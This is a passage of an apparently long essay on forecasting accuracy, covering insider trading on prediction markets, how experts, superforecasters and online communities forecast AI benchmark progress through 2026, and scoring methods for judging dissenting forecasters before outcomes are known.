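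### Who moves the price

Much of a market's accuracy may come from a small minority of its traders. *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors attribute Polymarket's accuracy to about 3 percent of traders, or roughly 50,000 accounts. The other traders mostly supply the money that the accurate ones win. The Good Judgment Project found its best 2 percent by scoring everyone, whereas a market's best traders profit without anyone having to identify them.

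Some of those traders may be AIs. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that a company's founder told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

Other successful traders may have inside information. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, describe a large spike in bets on war an hour before the American strikes began. The timing alone doesn't prove a leak, because people who follow military aircraft online might also have seen something unusual. In another suspicious case, Israel has charged a reservist with betting on military operations, according to Improve the News' *Israeli Reservist Charged for Betting on Military Operations*. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes insider trading on such markets as rampant.

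A bet like this makes the price more accurate, and a calibration study will count it as a success for the crowd. But when a soldier bets on an operation he knows is coming, the information comes from the institution that planned it. The warning may also come too late to help most people, because an hour is enough time to alert an enemy's air defences but not to evacuate a city.

Some people may even change the outcome they bet on. Servan-Schreiber lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the scandals of 2026. Such cases must be rare among a million questions and hardly affect the averages, but they matter more on a single question that a few people can control. Ordinary traders who suspect they are betting against insiders also have good reason to stop, which would leave markets on secret military plans thinner and easier to manipulate.

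## Forecasts of AI progress

In the million forecasts that Gilead's team collected, people tended to overestimate the likelihood of technological events. Most scored forecasts of AI capabilities, however, have been underestimates. Many of them concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who led a machine learning research group at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems his group had compiled. At the time, the best system solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected about 13 percent in 2022, 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024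 and 52 percent in 2025. The 2025 forecast astonished Steinhardt, who doubted that his own range would have included 50 percent.

AI scored 50.3 percent on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022, three years earlier than forecasters had expected. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters had considered such a high score very unlikely. They had also expected AI to score 57 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and it scored 68 percent. They slightly underestimated progress on understanding video and overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the system.

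The MATH forecast was so far off partly because of bad luck. Google published its record-breaking system, Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier, the record was about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked a little too high. But forecasters with more time and better tools did badly too. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the 2026 score. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

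Steinhardt then published his own predictions for 2023, when AI reached 69.6 percent on MATH. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he compared several groups on MATH and MMLU, and ranked Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and Hypermind. This is unusually direct evidence for an online community, because all the groups forecast the same two benchmarks. The evidence is thin, though, because the experts and superforecasters had forecast only 2024 and 2030. Steinhardt therefore judged them by the probability Metaculus gave, a year later, to results exceeding their ranges, which assumes that Metaculus was about right.

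### The tournament of 2022

Those experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Most of its 172 questions concerned long-run threats to humanity, but some could be checked within three years. The tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and submitted revised forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

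By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on each of the four AI measures.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
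| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four measures, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. Taken together, the results were therefore probably much closer to two to four times likelier on the experts' view than to the roughly 65 times found by multiplying the four ratios. The experts' 24.6 percent was not a good forecast either, so the results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more.

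Some of the experts' lead came from knowing about recent results. In the first round of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, apparently because they had missed Minerva, a model that had just scored 50 percent. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of it. Keeping up with new results is a real advantage for specialists, but a good generalist could easily do the same.

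Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

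Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as a typical participant from either group. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both favour such rules. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. The institute also found no relationship between accuracy on these questions and people's views about risks later this century.

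### An online survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its X followers and newsletter readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 respondents come close to an informal online expert community. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that 73 percent had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

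| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
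| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were close to the actual results. The jump on FrontierMath from 2 to 40 percent in a year was much easier to predict for respondents who knew about o3, a model OpenAI had just announced that scored 24 percent. The organisers added o3's results to the survey a few weeks after it opened. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

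People explained their reasoning, which helps show why some forecasts missed. Some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these might attract regulators. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew about 4.8-fold, from an actual starting point of roughly $6.4 billion, which was higher than the outdated figure in the survey.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. The group was therefore much better at predicting test scores than at predicting what companies, customers and the public would do.

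### Why the groups can't be ranked

For several reasons, the comparison does not show that the 421 newsletter readers forecast better than the superforecasters, who had given a 9.7 percent chance to what happened.

The newsletter readers forecast one year ahead, and the tournament's participants up to three. Errors about growth compound, as they do in epidemics. If a quantity grows 4.8 times a year and someone expects 2.5 times, their forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year and 7 after three. The tournament also ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas the newsletter readers had seen two years of rapid improvement.

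The two sets of figures also measure different things. The tournament's figures are probabilities given to a range of outcomes, and a wider range gets a higher probability. The survey's are medians, which don't show how confident a forecaster was. Someone whose median for FrontierMath was 40 percent might have thought anything from 5 to 90 percent possible, or might have been sure of the answer to within a point. The median alone doesn't justify giving two such forecasters the same score.

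A fair test would ask researchers, superforecasters and online communities the same questions on the same day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments of this kind on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

### A standing panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to that design. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its 339 experts are the people a government would consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

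The median expert expected AI to reach 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts expected 90 percent or more by then. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026, more than three years before 2030.

The panel also forecast time horizons, the length of the longest software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked what the time horizon would be at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the time horizon was 1.5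 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

The experts' figure almost exactly matches a simple trend. Doubling 1.5 hours every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, gives 3.4 hours by the end of December. The panel probably relied on this long-run trend, although the recent one was faster, and started from a measurement that was about to go out of date.

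By then, superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at this success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance more than the experts had.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The panel's median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more.

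On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast, and another AI took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted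 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis "the most classical and compelling" of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

If either proof counts, the panel's forecast for 2027 scores 0.81 and its forecast for 2030 scores 0.64, both much worse than a coin toss. Two of the problems were solved within eleven weeks, in the same year that AI overtook the panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030. One miss on a 10 percent forecast could be chance, but together these misses show that the panel underestimated AI's mathematical ability in general.

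Whether the proofs count depends on how the question is worded. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster called the phrase "substantially assisting" highly subjective. The institute plans to leave the decision to five mathematicians who specialise in the problem. It's hard to see how they could call either case less than substantial help. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, so that proof may not qualify. The median forecast on the Metaculus question was December 2035 when only 17 people had answered.

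On isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a larger crowd of 230 put the chance at 38 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the panel's 10 percent because the questions differ. Someone could think AI is fairly likely to solve the next problem before people do and still not expect a solution until 2040.

### A badly worded question

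The panel's best-known result came from a flawed question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance. But participants had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030.

A forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" is easy to confuse with a probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23, and so does an expert who thinks there is a 23 percent chance that the entire panel will choose it. Only the second expert's answer is a probability of rapid progress. After critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its paper and of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement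 of the panel.

The same critics thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be called slow, because it included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. One of the survey's authors replied that participants only had to choose the closest description, and that some had complained that the slow scenario had already arrived. The events of 2026 support the author on at least one point, because in the slow scenario AI still "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems in 2030.

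### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, tried to rank everyone's forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, that AI experts had done better but still expected too little progress, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thought that people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever a company leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

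His forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. For the end of 2026, he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath and 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the first figure and reached 53 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro. He also gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Three of his forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and he blames two mistakes for the others. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the past year would last, so he put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also failed to see that, on the scale where progress is steady, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

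AI researchers as a profession have a mixed forecasting record. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted 32 milestones six years before ChatGPT, and judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". The forecasts were worse when the survey was repeated in mid-2022. The scientists thought AI was years from writing a decent high school history essay, but it was doing so within months. In a third survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, which was nearly thirty years too late.

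Todd's ranking is worth taking seriously because it includes his own failures, but it is not a scored contest. He chose which forecasts to examine and had to interpret company leaders' remarks. His six-to-18-month rule is generous to them. A leader who gives something a 90 percent chance of happening within six months has a Brier score of 0.81 if it happens after 12. Company leaders also have two advantages that have little to do with forecasting skill. They see unreleased models, and they decide how much to spend on the next one, so they may have produced the outcome more than they predicted it, like the engineers behind TCP/IP.

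His article also records that most of the panel, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### The people who expected fast progress

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026 she forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time of her forecast could complete tasks of about five hours at that rate. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours.

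A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's next model. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's estimate was rough, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that take people longer than eight hours and the model could already do 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write long tasks fast enough to measure AI's progress through the end of the year, so it may be impossible to score her new forecast even if it is right.

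In August she checked ten other predictions from January on Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five fields, she had given an easier task an 80 percent chance of being achieved by the end of the year and a harder one a 20 percent chance.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Done | Not done |
| Organising events | Unclear | Far from done |
| Making films | Close | Not done |
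| Designing games | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done | Arguably done |

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but the table suggests a smaller gap. She gave five of the ten tasks an 80 percent chance and the other five a 20 percent chance, so if her probabilities were right, about five should be done by the end of December. AI had done three or four by the middle of August, which is a little ahead of schedule but not a worrying sign about her calibration. However, she judged the results herself, with help from two AI models that sometimes disagreed. People she respected had told her in January that the forecasts were probably too bullish.

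The AI Futures Project is the best-known group in this community. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) traced how named forecasters changed their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in the first months of 2026, as did several others. Of the forecasters FutureSearch tracked, only Todd expected AI to automate most mental work sooner at the end of 2025 than at the start. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

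*AI 2027* forecast faster progress than the world had made by mid-2026, according to its own team, which put the actual pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. At 75 percent, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take 16. The team left out some older predictions when it updated the figure. The scenario was too slow in places, such as revenue, where it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It was too fast about politics. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by the time the scenario said it would, and public concern about AI had hardly changed in the survey the team used to measure it.

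Their forecasts rest on explicit models, and the simplest of these fits on one line. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers, and U the factor at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. If the gain, u − 1, doubles every D months, the time remaining is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's figures are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which give about 21 months. The answer depends heavily on u, the speed-up, which nobody knows well. A survey of Anthropic's staff put it at 4, which gives 13 months. A METR experiment found at most 1.2, which gives 33 months, though METR thinks 1.2 is too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. The authors admitted they might have chosen their inputs to match what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

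### Better models or a standing lean

A group that always expects fast progress will look skilled for as long as progress is fast. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance that each new AI result will beat the general expectation, without looking at the question. If 85 percent of results beat it, this person's average Brier score is 0.15, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. If progress slows and only 30 percent beat it, the same forecasts would score 0.37. AI results from the same period also tend to beat or miss expectations together, so five years of good scores may be no more evidence of skill than one or two independent successes.

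Two facts support this unflattering explanation. The domain experts of 2022 also tended to expect more progress on climate technology, and were wrong. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the year's results no better than those who expected them later, and if anything slightly worse.

Other results are hard to explain by a lean in one direction alone, and suggest that the forecasters were trying to track the evidence. Cotra separated likely tasks from unlikely ones within each field, and by mid-August AI had done about three of the five she thought likely and at most one of the five she thought unlikely. The AI Digest respondents overestimated software repair and public concern, and underestimated revenue. The AI Futures Project moved its dates both earlier and later as evidence came in.

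They were mostly tracking the recent trend, which probably explains much of their advantage over the researchers who said 2054. Trend extrapolation did as well as anybody in the 2022 tournament, and it requires little knowledge of AI beyond the latest scores. It also explains where they failed, since nobody in the group seems to have predicted that progress would speed up. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others lengthened their timelines during 2025, shortly before the acceleration, and shortened them afterward. Cotra raised her January forecast only from 20 hours to 24.

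FutureSearch, which had revised its own date along with the rest, saw a problem in the pattern. Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any evidence that lets them do so should already have changed the forecast. Yet FutureSearch's author felt fairly sure which way the next revision would go.

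## Judging a dissenting community before the answer is known

Most of these forecasts about AI won't resolve for years, so readers have to decide how far to trust the forecasters before anyone can score them. Readers of Matthew Barnett's COVID warning in January 2020 were in the same position. Several tests can help, but the evidence for them varies a lot. The best supported test is a record of accuracy on many questions, followed by closeness to what other forecasters say and then by certain forecasting habits. AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people, but nobody has shown that they can judge a dissenting claim. Counting a community's past alarms makes sense, though researchers have rarely done it. Asking dissenters why the institution is wrong has the least evidence behind it.

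### A record of accuracy

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) compared many signs of skill using data from the Good Judgment Project. For 515 people who had forecast alone, they randomly split each person's questions into two halves. The correlation between people's performance on the two halves was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

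The table shows how well other signs predicted accuracy. The last column converts each correlation, r, into the chance of picking the more accurate of two randomly chosen forecasters using that sign alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions in the same period | 0.74 | 77% |
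| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 | 70% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 65% |
| Rank in the previous season | about 0.4 | 63% |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Score on reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Score on a test of political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Own rating of their expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

Having an advanced degree made no difference either. The contest was open to anyone, so these results don't show that professional knowledge is useless, but a forecaster's confidence in their own expertise is no guide to their accuracy.

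A good record becomes less informative with time. People's ranks in one season of the project correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.37 and 0.44. In the project's prediction markets, which ranked people by their earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. However, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found markets and surveys equally good at identifying the very best forecasters. Skill also carries over only partly between subjects. In Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration within an expert's specialty correlated with calibration outside it at 0.39. A community that did well on elections three years ago therefore deserves only a little extra trust on epidemics.

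All these figures describe individuals. A forum's members change, and a forum that becomes famous for a success will attract people who had no part in it. A community can still keep up a good record. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that Metaculus's combined forecast has ranked among the top ten on the site's own leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. That leaderboard compares the forecast with individual users, not with institutions.

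Ordinary accuracy scores can undervalue dissenters. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer because they rely on the same information. The 20th has noticed something else and gives a very different answer. A contribution score measures how much accuracy the crowd's average loses without a given person, so the 20th can score well by adding information that the others lack. The same method would work for a forum and a health agency. If averaging their forecasts would have beaten the agency's own over many past questions, officials should read the forum, even if it is less accurate than the agency.

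Few dissenting communities have enough scored forecasts to judge their forecasting skill, and most forums have only a handful of famous posts. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers to ask at least 100 questions that resolve within about nine months, if they have the resources.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Even an excellent record on questions that resolve within months may not help a reader choose between forecasts about 2100. The organisers of the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity hoped it would. After 38 short-run questions had resolved, they divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

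This result shows that accurate forecasters did not lean towards either side, so a reader can't settle the dispute by siding with them. It doesn't show that people who forecast well over three years forecast badly over eighty, because nobody can score the estimates for 2100 yet. Where researchers could score both short-term and long-term forecasts, the calibration of Tetlock's experts on the two correlated at 0.53.

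The tournament could also have missed a weak relationship. If half the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14 (0.2 × √0.5), and a sample of 169 people would fail to detect that roughly half the time.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback is slow and short-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

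### Comparison with other forecasters

Some methods score forecasts before the outcome is known by using other people's forecasts in its place. In proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, the organiser treats the crowd's combined forecast, c, as the true probability. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is then worse by (p − c)² than that of a forecast of c. If c is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25.

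Proxy scores predict accuracy surprisingly well. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, they correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on other questions, and at 0.52 when they used only each person's first forecast, which is available almost immediately. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes a related method that corrects for errors in the crowd's forecast. In a test on more than 1,000 people who had forecast over 100 geopolitical events, its scores came close to the Brier scores that people eventually received.

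Proxy scoring judges forecasters against the crowd's combined forecast. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), proxy scores reflect accuracy only if that forecast is an unbiased estimate of the truth, which a dissenting community disputes. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30 percent chance, a community gives it 90 percent, and 90 percent is correct. The community's proxy score is 0.57 and a conformist's is 0.21, where lower is better. Their expected scores on the actual outcome are 0.09 and 0.45. In early February 2020, when the median Metaculus forecast for COVID deaths was slightly over 10,000, proxy scoring would have ranked anyone who expected millions near the bottom.

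So peer scores are least useful where readers most want help. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups chosen by such scores, or even single forecasters, can be nearly as accurate as a much larger crowd. Using these smaller groups saves money, but it doesn't identify people who know better than the crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite evidence that the scores are slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than outstanding ones.

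The average penalty for differing from the crowd, (p − c)², can help separate a community that dissents selectively from one that dissents about everything. If a community differs from the crowd by 0.05 on 95 ordinary questions and by 0.6 on five important ones, its average penalty is about 0.02. A community that differs by 0.2 on all 100 has a penalty of 0.04. The second community disagrees much less on the five important questions, but it is probably the worse forecaster.

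Reciprocal scoring is a variation that Ezra Karger, an economist, and his colleagues introduced in 2021. Two teams each predict the other's forecast without seeing it. Their best strategy is usually to work out the truth, since the other team is trying to do the same. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring on outcomes, or no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly better answers than no reward and slightly worse answers than ordinary scoring, though the second difference could be due to chance. People took as long and consulted as many sources as they did under ordinary scoring. In another study, two teams of experienced forecasters used the method to estimate how different policies would affect COVID deaths. Outcomes can't fully settle such a question,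 because we never see what would have happened in the same country under a different policy. But a team that has noticed something the other team is likely to miss will get a better score by leaving it out of its forecast.

In a similar exercise in the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted each other's. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent.

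One explanation is that people who understand their opponents' arguments end up less worried. Another is that people tend to assume others share their opinions, so those with unusual opinions guess other people's views badly whether or not their own are right. The scores on the 38 resolved questions favour neither the worried nor the unworried, and they deserve more weight because they depend on what happened.

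Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy devised a method that can select an answer given by only a minority. It asks people for their answer and for the share of others they expect to agree, then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65 percent of people say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expect 75 percent to say "yes". "No" then has 35 percent support instead of the expected 25, so the method chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works here because people who know the capital expect many others to get it wrong, while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect others to agree.

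The "surprisingly popular" method is the only one of these designed to help a correct minority, and it has done well on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. It is less suited to forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome of a future event the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. Any belief that is more common than people realise will also look surprisingly popular, including a false rumour that spreads in private chat groups.

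### Forecasting habits

Accurate forecasters tend to revise their forecasts often and in small steps, two of the habits in the table. The size of the steps predicts accuracy better than their frequency does, but it is a less trustworthy sign in a dissenter because it partly measures conformity. In the same data, people who made large revisions also tended to be far from the crowd (a correlation of 0.66), while how often people revised had almost nothing to do with their distance from it (−0.10). Frequent revision is therefore a better sign than small revisions when judging an unorthodox forum. In the first weeks of an epidemic, a single report of spread between people can justify a large revision.

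Written explanations also offer clues to a community's accuracy. Studies of forecasting tournaments found that people who compared an event with similar past events were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32, while those who wrote more about the future did slightly worse. This evidence is useful for judging forums because people there explain themselves at length. A reader can easily see, for example, whether a thread about a new virus discusses how earlier outbreaks ended.

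Asking people how they think is much less useful. Popular accounts of forecasting favor "foxes", who draw on many ideas, over "hedgehogs", who rely on one. Foxes did forecast better among Tetlock's experts, but self-described foxes in the Good Judgment Project were not significantly more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that questionnaires lose value once people learn which answers look good. Members of a community that prizes open-mindedness will know those answers especially well.

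Tests of ability may be more promising. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy and was most useful before people had a track record. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a short test that predicts more than 60 percent of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. That is a correlation of at least 0.77, about as good as a track record. But if a forum's members volunteered to take such a test, the people who wrote its most alarming posts might not be among them.

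Nobody seems to have measured whether people who put dates and probabilities on their claims, or who publish their errors, forecast better than others. PlanB, the Bitcoin forecaster, gave clear prices and deadlines and was badly wrong. But readers can't judge forecasters by their accuracy without these habits. A community that lists its own misses, as Ajeya Cotra and Jacob Steinhardt did on AI, can still be wrong, but its readers will find out sooner.

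### AI forecasters as an outside check

AI forecasting systems can now give a second opinion on a forum's claim in minutes. Until recently, anyone who wanted one had to find a willing expert. These systems usually consist of a general model, such as GPT or Claude, and a program that searches for news, runs the model several times and combines the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

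Metaculus has found much the same in its own contests between its ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. The score for each yes/no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, roughly what they would score if they always gave the outcome 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they averaged −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

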